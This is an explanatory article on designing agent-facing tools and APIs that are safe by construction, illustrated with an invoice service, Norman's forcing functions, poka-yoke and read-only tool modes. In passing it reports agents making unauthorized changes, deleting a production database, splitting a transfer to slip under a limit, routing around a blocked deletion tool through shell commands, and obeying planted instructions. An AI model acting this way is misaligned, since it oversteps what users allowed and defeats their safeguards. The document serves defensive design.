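# Designing agent-facing tools and APIs to be safe by construction

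## What agent-facing tools are and what "safe by construction" means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a named operation that the agent can call with arguments. It can be a function in a program, a command, or an endpoint of an API (the interface through which one program uses another). Some tools only read data, but others change records, send messages, move money or delete files, and the effects of calling one of these by mistake last after the conversation ends.

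Agents often make mistaken tool calls even when nobody is attacking them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized. The rate ranged from 5.5% for the most careful model to 25.9% for the least careful. The operator of an email service can't choose which model will call it, so tool designers assume that some calls will be mistaken and build the tool to limit what those calls can do.

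### One tool call from start to finish

For example, a company might bill its customers through an online invoice service that offers agents three tools: `list_invoices`, `get_invoice` and `delete_invoice`. A bookkeeper asks an agent to clear out the duplicate invoices for a customer called Acme.

Along with that request, the model receives the tool schemas, the machine-readable definitions of the tools. The harness, which is the program around the model, supplies them. One of them might look like this:

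```json
{
  "name": "delete_invoice",
  "description": "Delete an invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "invoice_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["invoice_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide says the company's API injects such definitions into the system message, so they reach the model as text and take up room in its context. The model then emits a call consisting of the name `delete_invoice` and the argument `1042`. This call alone doesn't delete the invoice, because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness picks up the call, attaches a credential that the bookkeeper granted earlier, and forwards both to the service. The service checks the credential, runs its own code and deletes the record. The harness then adds the service's result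 to the conversation as text, and the model reads it and either emits another call or finishes.

Many services offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting language models to outside data and tools. The service runs an MCP server, and the harness (which MCP calls the "host") runs one client for each server it connects to. The client sends `tools/list` to fetch the tools' schemas and `tools/call` to use a tool (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The protocol has had no sessions since its July 2026 revision, so a server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The specification recommends that servers with logged-in callers check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that identifier.

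### Who can see and enforce what

Four parties have a hand in the deletion of invoice 1042.

| Party | What it can see | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the model | Training data and the requests that reach its API | The model's general tendencies and the format of its calls |
| Agent builder: combines model, harness and tools | The conversation, the schemas, every call and result | Which tools the model gets; checks and approval prompts in the harness |
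| Tool provider: runs the invoice service | The call, the credential, its own records | Everything that happens inside the service |
| User: the bookkeeper | The request and whatever the harness displays | How much power the credential carries; approval, if the harness asks |

MCP deliberately divides information this way. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that servers should not be able to read all of it. The invoice service therefore cannot check whether the bookkeeper wanted this deletion. It does have a record that invoice 1042 went to Acme on Monday, but the model has that information only if an earlier result included it.

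The Model Context Protocol also demands more of servers than of clients. Servers must validate all inputs and implement access controls, while clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Its overview states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its user consent principles, so a provider who receives a valid call has no evidence that a person saw it first.

### Why APIs for programmers behave differently under agents

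A programmer reads an API's documentation once, writes code against it, tests the code and then runs it unchanged for months. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* that an agent works from the machine-readable description each time it plans a step. An agent that receives only the schema won't see a warning on a separate documentation page. Because the agent composes its calls as it works, a particular combination of arguments may get its first test on live data.

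Agents also call tools quickly and retry often. An agent deleting the wrong invoices can get through forty before anyone looks, while a person deleting them by hand may notice the mistake after the second. Retrying is dangerous when a response goes missing. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes a request that succeeds on the server but whose reply is lost. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the request had failed, so it can't work out the right next step unless the tool returns more information. Wang kept the model, task and injected failure the same, changed only the interface, and found that tools with explicit information about their effects and safeguards on them cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points across three model families.

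The last difference is that an agent has to interpret its task. A programmer decides in advance when a program should call `delete_invoice`, but an agent has to work out what the bookkeeper meant by "duplicate". One task in *Task Success Is Not Enough* asked the model to send Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to a colleague, but the thread contained two messages from Alice with that subject. Although the system prompt told every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, the models made a change without asking 38.8% of the time on ambiguous tasks.

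### The definition and its test

A tool is safe by construction, with respect to some stated property, if its own code guarantees that property for every call it accepts, whatever the caller intends. The test is whether the property would still hold if the model were replaced by any other caller with the same tools and credential, such as a weaker model, a buggy script, a program that fills in arguments at random, or a saboteur. A property that holds only because a particular model is careful fails this test.

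The guarantee covers the effects of an agent's calls, though the agent may still attempt violations. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counts attempted violations separately from those that take effect. In one of its examples, an agent tried to transfer $2,000, which was above the permitted limit. The environment blocked the call, so this was an attempted violation in which no money moved.

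For mistakes that a tool lets through, the property that matters most is recoverability. Let *S* be the set of states the service can be in, *C* the call sequences that the credential permits, and *R* the recoveries available afterwards. The service is recoverable by construction within a boundary *B* and a time *T* if

∀ *s* ∈ *S*, ∀ *c* ∈ *C*, ∃ *r* ∈ *R* : *r*(*c*(*s*)) =_B *s*, with *r* complete within *T*.

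This means that from every state, after every permitted sequence of calls, some available recovery can return everything inside the boundary, in time, to the state it was in before the calls. Each qualifier rules out a weaker guarantee that sounds similar.

*Every state.* Suppose an agent marks an invoice as paid and the "undo" sets it to unpaid. That restores the old state only if the invoice was unpaid before, not if it was overdue or in dispute. Researchers in automated planning build this point into their definitions. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) calls an action uniformly *S*-reversible when one fixed sequence of further actions undoes it from every state in *S* where it applies. The formula above is more lenient because *r* may depend on *s* and *c*, which allows recovery from a saved copy.

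Safety by construction has to cover every permitted sequence of calls, because calls that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. For example, a trash folder makes deletion recoverable, but not if the same credential also permits `empty_trash`. Limits on amounts have the same weakness. In another run of the transfer example, the agent split the $2,000 into two transfers of $1,000, and a check on each transfer alone would have accepted both.

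*Available recovery* means that someone named in the guarantee can carry out *r* when it is needed, and that the information *r* requires still exists. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, each tool, before acting, saves what its inverse will need, because nothing can reconstruct a dropped database afterwards. Recovery that depends on luck does not meet this condition. When an agent deleted the startup PocketOS's production database in April 2026, the cloud host recovered the data, but Tom's Hardware reported that the host had first indicated it could not.

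An undo promise needs a stated boundary, because even a perfect undo leaves a line in the audit log and so can't restore everything to its earlier state. The provider has to say what the promise covers. *L3M* (2026), a harness with built-in undo, has a separate class for effects that outsiders may have noticed before the undo, because it can roll back only what belongs to the agent. The boundary also has to account for other people's work. If a colleague edits an invoice after the agent does, a plain rollback erases the colleague's edit too. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ran recovery experiments on files, databases and browser editors, and found that success depended on what the system had captured beforehand and what had changed since.

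A provider that calls an action reversible has to state how long recovery may take and how long it stays on offer. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) shows how little "reversible" means without a limit. Its example is a shopping agent that can undo adding an item to a cart in one step, at a cost of 1. Undoing an order that has shipped costs at least 12, made up of 10 for the return, 1 to find the item again and 1 to put it back in the cart. The item may sell out at that last step, which sends the agent back to search, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit even though the recovery eventually succeeds.

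### The invoice rule in two places

Suppose the company wants to stop agents from deleting invoices that have been sent to customers. In one design, the agent builder writes this rule into the system prompt, and the service permanently deletes any invoice whose identifier it receives. In the other, the service checks the invoice's status in the same database transaction as the deletion and rejects the request unless the invoice is a draft. Deleted drafts stay in a trash folder for 30 days. The agent's credential allows it to restore them, but not to empty the trash or turn a sent invoice back into a draft.

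| What happens | Rule only in the prompt | Rule in the service |
|---|---|---|
| The builder switches to another model | Compliance may change | The rule holds |
| A nightly script uses the same credential | The script never receives the rule | The rule holds |
| A colleague sends invoice 1042 just after the agent has read it as a draft | The agent deletes a sent invoice | The service sees the new status and rejects the call |
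| A customer's note on an invoice contains planted instructions to delete it | The planted text may override the rule | The rule holds |
| The agent deletes the wrong draft | The draft is gone | The bookkeeper can have it restored for 30 days |

The agent can still choose the wrong duplicate under either design. The service's version guarantees only that a wrong choice never affects a sent invoice and that the company has a month to reverse it.

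Rules in prompts reduce violations but don't prevent them all. In a smaller trial within *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a stricter instruction to confirm before acting cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71% in three models, though they also completed fewer tasks. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a small model acting as a customer-service agent had an airline's written policy in its prompt, yet 66.3% of its state-changing calls broke a clause of that policy. With a deterministic check in front of the tools, the rate was 2.6%. A looser reading of one clause lowers the rate without the check to 36.8%. Stronger models do better but still break rules. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt carried out forbidden calls in about 15% of the episodes designed to provoke them.

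The model cannot fix some of these failures. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) put an organization's rules in the prompt but withheld the facts about particular records that an agent needs to apply them. Violations in risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, but no further. Those facts are usually in the provider's database, so the service is a good place to check whether an action follows the rules.

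### What the term leaves out

The check that Yu and colleagues built runs in the agent builder's harness. The replace-the-caller test shows that the check's guarantee depends on that harness, because it still applies if the model inside is swapped but not if a different program uses the same credential. Approval prompts in the client have the same limit, and they also depend on the person who reads them. Monitoring can alert the company that an agent deleted invoice 1042, perhaps within seconds, but the invoice stays deleted unless the monitoring can also stop the call or trigger a recovery.

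Safety by construction overlaps with security against attackers, but the two differ. Security engineers mainly want to keep outsiders from getting a credential or doing more than it allows. An invoice service can do that flawlessly and still let an authorized agent erase ten years of accounts in a minute. The test covers one kind of attack, since "any other caller" includes an agent that has read planted instructions. Gaikwad concludes that access decisions belong at the API, because injected text can override the prompt.

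### Four places to act on a mistake

A tool can be designed so that the agent has no way to express a mistaken call. The invoice service could offer no delete operation, or one that accepts only drafts the agent created. OpenAI's guide recommends a mild form of this. If the application already knows which order a refund concerns, `submit_refund()` should take no arguments and code should fill in the order number, so the model cannot name the wrong order. Removing an option works only where the designer knows in advance that no caller will need it.

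A tool can refuse a call when it arrives. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified checks on agents' calls, sorts violations into five kinds. They range from malformed arguments, which a schema can reject, to calls that the rules forbid even with the user's approval, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The tool can enforce a rule this way only if the rule is precise enough for code to evaluate. Code can evaluate "do not delete sent invoices" but not "do not delete invoices the customer might still ask about".

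A tool can show the effect of an action before carrying it out, such as by listing the eleven invoices that a bulk deletion would remove. This helps with mistakes of interpretation, which no fixed rule catches, as long as someone who can spot the error looks at the list. But a preview that callers can skip fails the replace-the-caller test.

It can instead undo the effect. This doesn't require predicting which calls will turn out wrong, but it only works if the effect stays inside the boundary. Some effects, such as external email and payments, always leave the boundary, and *CoAgent* classes these two as unrecoverable. An invoice addressed to the wrong customer therefore has to be caught before the agent sends it.

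## Mistake-proofing, forcing functions and affordances

Factories, carmakers and hospitals dealt with mistaken actions long before agents existed, and tool designers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. Some of it applies to agents unchanged, but some rests on facts about people, such as how quickly they lose patience, and needs rethinking first.

### Affordances and signifiers

The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on the animal as well as the object. A flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at the person's knee height, so a seat that suits an adult may be too high for a child. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. An object's name doesn't limit what it affords, since a stone used as a paperweight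 can also be thrown as a missile.

Under this definition, the affordances of `delete_invoice` are whatever its code will do for a caller with a given credential. If the service accepts `*` as an invoice identifier, those affordances include deleting every invoice, even though the tool's description mentions deleting only one.

Don Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 and later regretted how people used it. Norman (1999) explains in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* that he had meant perceived affordances, the actions a user believes are possible. His example is a button on a computer screen. A person can click anywhere on the screen, so drawing a button adds no ability and only shows where a click will be useful. In *Signifiers, not affordances*, a 2008 column for the magazine Interactions, he told designers to forget affordances and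 provide "signifiers", his word for any perceivable cue to what an action means.

A tool's name and description are signifiers. Adding "use only on drafts" to the description of `delete_invoice` changes the signifier but not the affordance, because the service will still delete a sent invoice.

### Constraints and forcing functions

A constraint limits what someone can do or is likely to do. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman distinguishes four kinds and illustrates three of them with a Lego motorcycle that people assemble without instructions. Cultural constraints put the red light at the back, where brake lights go. Semantic constraints, which come from the meaning of the situation, put the windshield in front of the rider. A logical constraint settles the last piece, because only one place remains. Physical constraints work through shape, like a plug that fits its socket in only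 one orientation. Norman's 1999 article adds the most important distinction for tools, which is that people can violate logical and cultural constraints but not physical ones. Service code that rejects a call is the closest software equivalent to a physical constraint.

Norman's complaint about batteries suggests that designers can either prevent a wrong input or make it work. A manufacturer could shape a battery so that it fits only the right way round, or design the contacts so that it works either way. Likewise, an invoice tool could reject any date not in year-month-day order, which stops it from reading 3 April as 4 March. It could also accept either an invoice's printed number or its internal identifier, so that the agent doesn't have to tell them apart, provided that no value can be both.

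A forcing function is a constraint that prevents the next step until a required condition is met. Norman takes three types from safety engineering.

An *interlock* makes operations happen in the right order. A microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door, and an automatic car won't leave Park unless the driver presses the brake. Most cash machines hold back the money until the customer takes the card, an example from design researcher Dan Lockton's catalog of such devices. For an agent, the service could give `update_invoice` a required `version` argument, a random string that only `get_invoice` returns and that changes with every edit. The service would reject any update whose string is out of date. This prevents callers from overwriting a version of the invoice they haven't fetched, but it doesn't ensure that the model takes the fetched contents into account.

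The coding agent built at Zup, a Brazilian software company, has no interlock that forces the model to read a file before editing it, but its edit tool comes close. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sometimes edited files from stale or imagined contents. The team's system prompt therefore tells the model to read a file first, though the paper acknowledges that this relies on the model's compliance. The edit tool provides a better safeguard by requiring the model to supply the exact old text it wants to replace. The team added this requirement to stop the model from truncating long files, but it also helps here, because a model that has imagined the file will usually supply text that isn't there, leaving nothing to replace.

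A *lock-in* keeps an operation going until it is properly finished. For example, a word processor shows a warning when someone tries to close a document without saving. An invoice service could similarly refuse `finish_import` while any imported payment lacks a matching invoice. Lock-ins suit agents less well than the other types do, because an agent can always stop making calls. The provider therefore has to keep the import provisional until `finish_import` succeeds, so that an abandoned import changes nothing.

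A *lockout* keeps someone out of a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous event. Norman's examples are the pin in a fire extinguisher and the stairwell gate that stops fleeing people from running past the ground floor into the basement. A `reset_database` tool can work the same way if its only argument is limited to the names of three test databases, because the tool will then reject the production database's name. The service has to make this check, not the harness.

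### Poka-yoke and the hierarchy of controls

Manufacturers arrived at similar devices through quality control. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, promoted what he called poka-yoke, Japanese for "mistake-proofing". In *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, Grout and Downs define a poka-yoke as any mechanism that prevents a mistake or "makes the mistake obvious at a glance". Shingo's *Zero Quality Control Source Inspection and the Poka-Yoke System* describes 112 of them, most of which cost less than $100.

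A control poka-yoke stops the process until someone corrects the error, while a warning poka-yoke only draws attention to it. The encyclopedia entry *Poka Yoke* recommends control devices for rapid mass production, where a machine can produce a lot of scrap before anyone reacts, and warnings where an error costs little. An agent that can delete forty invoices before anyone looks resembles a fast production line.

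Devices of both types detect errors by one of three methods:

- *Contact methods* check a part's shape or position, as when a steel pin on a fixture keeps out a part that is the wrong way round. A tool does this when it rejects a customer number in the field for an invoice number.
- *Fixed-value methods* check a count. In Shingo's best-known case, workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. They began by setting two springs in a dish, so that a leftover spring revealed the omission. A bulk deletion tool can require the number of invoices that the agent expects to delete and refuse if the filter matches a different number.
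- *Motion-step methods* check that the steps happened in order. The `version` argument is one of these as well as an interlock.

The count check is particularly useful for agents because it catches some mistaken requests that are otherwise valid. A filter for "Acme" that also matches "Acme Holdings" is well formed, and the credential permits the deletion. If the agent expected 11 invoices and the filter matches 46, the service can detect a problem without any information about what the bookkeeper wanted. The check misses the error if the agent gets its expected count by running the same faulty filter.

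The hierarchy of controls is a ranking used in workplace safety to choose among safeguards. The version from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has five levels, ordered from most to least effective.

| Level | In a workplace | In the invoice service |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | Offer agents no delete operation |
| Substitution | Use a less dangerous material | Offer archiving in place of deletion |
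| Engineering controls | Put a guard on the machine | Reject the deletion of any sent invoice |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and post warnings | State the rule in the prompt or tool description |
| Protective equipment | Issue gloves and goggles | Keep a backup that the agent cannot touch |

The order largely follows how much each safeguard depends on people behaving well, which the replace-the-caller test also measures. The bottom row fits loosely. Gloves rank last partly because each worker has to remember to wear them, but a service can make backups whatever the agent does. The hierarchy also has no level for recovery, because it was developed to prevent injuries, which nobody can undo. A provider that can reliably restore deleted records should rank that ability well above a warning.

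### From hardware to programming interfaces

Software engineers applied the same thinking to the interfaces that programmers use. Joshua Bloch, who designed parts of Java's standard library, argued in a widely circulated talk that an API should be easy to use and hard to misuse. Scott Meyers, who writes about C++, proposed nearly the same rule as the most important design guideline. One of his standard examples is a date built from three plain integers. A programmer can easily swap the day and the month, and the compiler accepts the result. If `Day` and `Month` are separate types, the swapped version doesn't compile.

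In 2008, Linux kernel developer Rusty Russell turned the principle into a ten-point scale. An interface scores 10 if it is impossible to get wrong and 9 if misuse fails to compile. It scores 7 if its obvious use is probably correct, 6 if its name explains how to use it, and 5 if it always breaks at runtime when misused. It scores 3 if programmers have to read the documentation to get it right, and 1 if they have to find the right mailing-list thread.

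The scale needs reordering for agents. A compiler can catch a programmer's mistake before the code touches live data, so an error at runtime comes late. For an agent's call, the service's check on arrival is often the only one. If the service checks before it changes anything, a refusal results in only one failed call, so runtime refusal belongs near the top. Obvious uses and clear names belong lower because they depend on how a particular model interprets them.

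Programmers often misuse cryptographic libraries when the interface makes misuse easy. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, checked 11,748 apps against six basic rules and found that 88% broke at least one. In one common mistake, programmers asked a Java function for the AES cipher without specifying a mode, and the function defaulted to one that encrypts identical blocks identically. The output looked scrambled and the program ran without an error, so nothing alerted the programmer to the problem.

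In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues gave 256 Python programmers tasks to complete with one of five libraries. Good documentation and examples helped them write working code, but did not help them make it secure. In about a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer believed the code was secure when it was not. This is a reason to give a tool a safe default rather than explain a dangerous one. If `send_invoice` emails the customer unless the caller sets `draft` to true, some callers will leave the argument out and email the customer by mistake.

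*Building effective agents* (Anthropic, December 2024) explicitly applies poka-yoke to agents. While building an agent for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths, such as `src/config.py`, after the agent had moved out of the project's root directory. What a relative path refers to depends on the current directory. The engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which spell out the location from the top of the file system, so the model no longer had to keep track of a directory that the call didn't mention. They reported that the model then used the tool flawlessly, but gave no error rates for either version. An absolute path can still name the wrong file, so the change removes only one source of error.

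### What a forcing function can cost

A randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals measured the benefit and harm of a forcing function in software. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole have a much higher risk of bleeding. Ordering systems already warned about the pair, but clinicians ignore many such warnings, as AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes.

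Brian Strom and colleagues therefore built what Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop". A soft stop only shows an alert, and a hard stop blocks the order. Theirs blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the block either by entering the prevention of one type of pneumonia as the reason for the order or by telephoning the pharmacist.

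The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the combination. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered (desired response) | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
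| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The adjusted odds of reordering under the new alert were about an eighth of those under usual practice. But the trial ended early, in February 2007, after about six months. Four patients in the alert group had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. The hospitals' ethics board had initially objected to the trial because its members thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

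The alert could count as effective and still be harmful because the trial treated any order that the clinician did not repeat as a desired response, even an order for a drug that the patient needed. A tool provider that counts refused calls as prevented accidents will make the same error. It also has to check how many of the refused calls were correct and what happened to the task afterwards.

Wider evidence supports the benefit, though less firmly than the overall count of positive studies suggests. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Only 8 of the 13 randomized trials reported an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies without randomization, and most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria. A Yale review of 32 studies on hard stops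 found that they worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared the two directly, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

The Yale review also found people working around the stops. In one hospital, clinicians avoided a note template because it made them state the purpose of chemotherapy. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022) warn in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* that such workarounds look helpful at first but frequently endanger patients. Norman gives the same warning about physical devices. Train operators used to tie down the "dead man's switch", a control that stops the train when the operator lets go.

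### Agents as the users

Agents read text where people see shapes. Norman describes a popular small airplane with identical switches for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots on the ground who meant to raise the flaps sometimes raised the wheels instead. Differently shaped knobs would help a pilot tell the controls apart, just as tool names less alike than `void_invoice` and `void_invoices` would help an agent. Many aircraft also have a sensor that keeps the gear from retracting while the plane's weight is on its wheels. The sensor works whatever the pilot sees or believes, and a service that refuses to void a paid invoice protects against an agent's mistakes in the same way. Forcing functions therefore work for agents as they do for people, while signifiers need to be translated into words and tested on the models that will read them. Norman insists that only observation can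 show whether users share a designer's conventions. A provider can easily observe agents by running hundreds of trial tasks in an afternoon, but the next model may read the same words differently.

Agents also don't tire of being interrupted, so providers can use interlocks on them far more freely than on people. An extra read before every update adds a little time and expense. Clinicians dismiss up to 95% of alerts, according to the Yale team, and the usual advice is to interrupt them rarely. That advice still applies to any step that a person must approve.

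The same difference weakens safeguards that work by being annoying. The Philadelphia alert relied on clinicians finding the override a nuisance and being honest about the reason. An agent that learns that "pneumonia prevention" unlocks an order can enter those words immediately, whether or not they are true. A required `reason` field leaves a useful record, but it constrains an agent only if the service can check the reason against something the agent didn't write. Similarly, if a permission expires every ten minutes and the harness renews it automatically, the renewal defeats the safeguard in the same way that a weight on the pedal defeats a dead man's switch.

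Blocked agents may look for another route, as blocked people do. Pinto and colleagues found that blocking direct file deletion achieved nothing while the agent could still delete files through shell commands. They concluded that restrictions have to be consistent across all tools with overlapping abilities. Like Gibson's stone, a tool affords more than its name suggests. It is better for a provider to attach the rule to the invoice itself, so that every operation that could remove or overwrite a sent invoice passes through one check.

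Providing a way to handle legitimate exceptions matters more once the other routes are closed. Norman praises the stairwell gate because it makes people notice that they are leaving the ground floor but isn't so awkward that they prop it open. An invoice service that refuses to delete a sent invoice can offer `request_deletion`, which sends the case to the bookkeeper and gives the agent no way to approve it. The bookkeeper has to see the request promptly, or a correct deletion will wait as those four patients did.

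## Separating read-only from state-changing tools

An agent can call `list_invoices` repeatedly without changing the accounts, but calling `delete_invoice` changes them. If a provider puts lookups and changes in separate tools, an agent builder can restrict the changes and let the lookups run freely. The provider and the builder first need to agree on what counts as a read.

### What counts as a read

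A read is an operation that makes no change the caller can be considered to have requested, within a boundary the provider declares. The boundary excludes logs and caches, since nearly every service writes a log line when it answers a request. In the notation used earlier for recoverability, an operation *c* is a read within *B* if *c*(*s*) =_B *s* for every state *s* and every combination of arguments.

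This definition draws on two older ones. The first is command-query separation, which Bertrand Meyer (1997) applies to the operations of a program's objects in *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. Fowler (2005) explains in *Command Query Separation* that a query returns a result without changing the system's observable state, while a command changes the state and returns nothing. Meyer's lecture slides summarize the principle as "Asking a question shouldn't change the answer". It bars only side effects that another query could detect. Barnett and colleagues (2006) give an internal cache as their standard example of a permitted side effect, because the function writes to the cache but its callers can't tell.

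The second source is HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most APIs use. The IETF's *RFC 9110*, the current standard, calls a request method "safe" if the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, but POST and DELETE are not. A safe request may still have side effects, such as logging the request or charging an advertiser for a click, but the client "cannot be held accountable" for them.

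The line between reads and writes has never been entirely clear. Kaphan (1995), writing from Amazon to the group drafting HTTP, did not count log entries or last-accessed dates as side effects, but he pointed out that a script could perform financial transactions based on those dates. A provider therefore has to declare which of its operations it treats as reads.

The half of Meyer's principle that bars state-changing operations from returning a result doesn't suit agents. An agent that creates an invoice needs the new invoice's number, so a state-changing tool should return a result. Fowler also breaks this rule for the operation that removes the top item from a stack and returns it.

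### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching pages before the user clicked on the links to them. HTTP defines some methods, including GET, as safe, partly so that programs can prefetch pages without causing harm. But many websites had ordinary links that deleted things, and browsers follow ordinary links with GET, so prefetching a link could delete something the user had never clicked to delete.

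One of those sites was Backpack, an online organizer that 37signals had launched the same week. Freitag's *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator* quotes the company's account, which says users reported that their pages were "disappearing". The Accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this". An "Are you sure?" dialog didn't prevent this, because the dialog relied on JavaScript in the page and the Accelerator requested the link's address without running that code. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reports that users also complained of deleted accounts, and that 37signals blocked the program within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Another user couldn't stay logged in to his webmail, apparently because the Accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

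The two companies disagreed about whose fault it was. Google's Marissa Mayer said the Accelerator skipped addresses containing a question mark, on the assumption that links that perform actions usually have one. Jason Fried of 37signals acknowledged that deletion should technically use a button, not a link, but said Google had to allow for the many sites that depart from standards. The standard of the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, noted that this wording leaves room for exceptions. The current IETF standard is stricter, and if an address such as `page?do=delete` performs an unsafe action, the site's owner must disable that action for safe methods such as GET.

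Backpack's delete links failed the replace-the-caller test. The Accelerator had the user's login but skipped the dialog, and the server deleted the page anyway.

### What the split buys an agent

Fowler argues for separating queries from operations that change state because programmers can then add queries anywhere and reorder them with much more confidence. With tools separated the same way, an agent can fetch an invoice again before editing it, or repeat a lookup after a timeout, without asking anyone.

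Waghmare and Sufi counted how often various policies would have required a person's approval in 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, which contained 8,761 tool calls. A policy that required approval for writes but not reads would have led to 1,895 requests, or about 22% of the calls, and the other 78% could have run unattended.

The split also lets a builder make a whole session read-only. If the bookkeeper only wants to know which customers are late paying, the agent doesn't need any state-changing tools. Planted instructions to delete an invoice can't succeed in that session, as long as the read-only restriction holds.

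A tool that mixes reads and writes loses both advantages. Compare these two ways of offering the same operations on files:

```text
manage_files(action, path, content)
    action: "list", "read", "write" or "delete"

list_files(path)
read_file(path)
write_file(path, content)
delete_file(path)
```

By the definition above, `manage_files` is not a read, because it changes files for some arguments. A harness that sets permissions per tool must either ask a person to approve every directory listing or let deletions through without approval. It also can't offer the tool in a read-only session. With `manage_files`, one wrong argument can delete a file, whereas a model in a session without a separate `delete_file` tool can't make that call. In *The State-Changing Tool*, Aldecoa likewise recommends separate tools for refunding and cancelling orders, rather than options on `manage_order`.

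A builder who has to use a tool that both reads and writes can write rules about its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi rate the tool by its broadest effect and lower the rating only for specific, recognized forms of a call. This order matters if a provider later adds, for example, a "move" action to `manage_files`. A rule that permits only "list" and "read" will block the new action, but a rule that blocks only "write" and "delete" will let it through. An optional argument can also turn an apparent read into a write. An AI assistant helping with Waghmare and Sufi's review rated `browser_find` as harmless because it overlooked an option that names an output file.

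Separate tools take up more of the model's context. GitHub (2025) noted that a user who wanted only `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read` had to load two groups containing 27 tools, so it began letting users choose tools individually. A provider can also combine several lookups in one tool, which stays read-only as long as it includes no write operations.

### Levels of enforcement, from weakest to strongest

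A name like `get_report` implies that the tool only reads data, but the code behind it can still change data. A read-only flag in the tool schema doesn't prevent this on its own either. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a server can flag a tool as read-only and delete files anyway.

*Filtering the tool list.* GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* says users can turn it on with an `X-MCP-Readonly` header, a `/readonly` URL or a command-line flag. The server then offers only the tools labeled as read-only. The code reproduced in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* also excludes tools with no label, so if a developer forgets to label a new tool, it is unavailable in this mode instead of exposing a write.

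The filter may not run when an operator expects it to. In March 2026 the contributor furkankoykiran (2026) reported that the server ignored the command-line flag in HTTP mode, leaving tools such as `merge_pull_request` available and working. A maintainer replied that this was not a mistake, since individual users could still set the header. But someone who had started the server with the flag could have believed that every session was read-only. Even when the filter runs, it does not change the credential's permissions, so an agent with a command line and a write-enabled access token can bypass it, much as Zup's agent could still delete files through shell commands.

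About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to Model Context Protocol. This optional safeguard therefore covers few users, though many of the rest presumably leave it off deliberately because they want their agents to write code and open pull requests.

*Inspecting the query.* Many database tools accept a query in SQL, the standard database language, and some try to allow only reads by checking that the query begins with `SELECT`. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this isn't sufficient evidence, because a query can call functions. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, all of these statements begin with the right word:

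```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices;
SELECT nextval('invoice_number');
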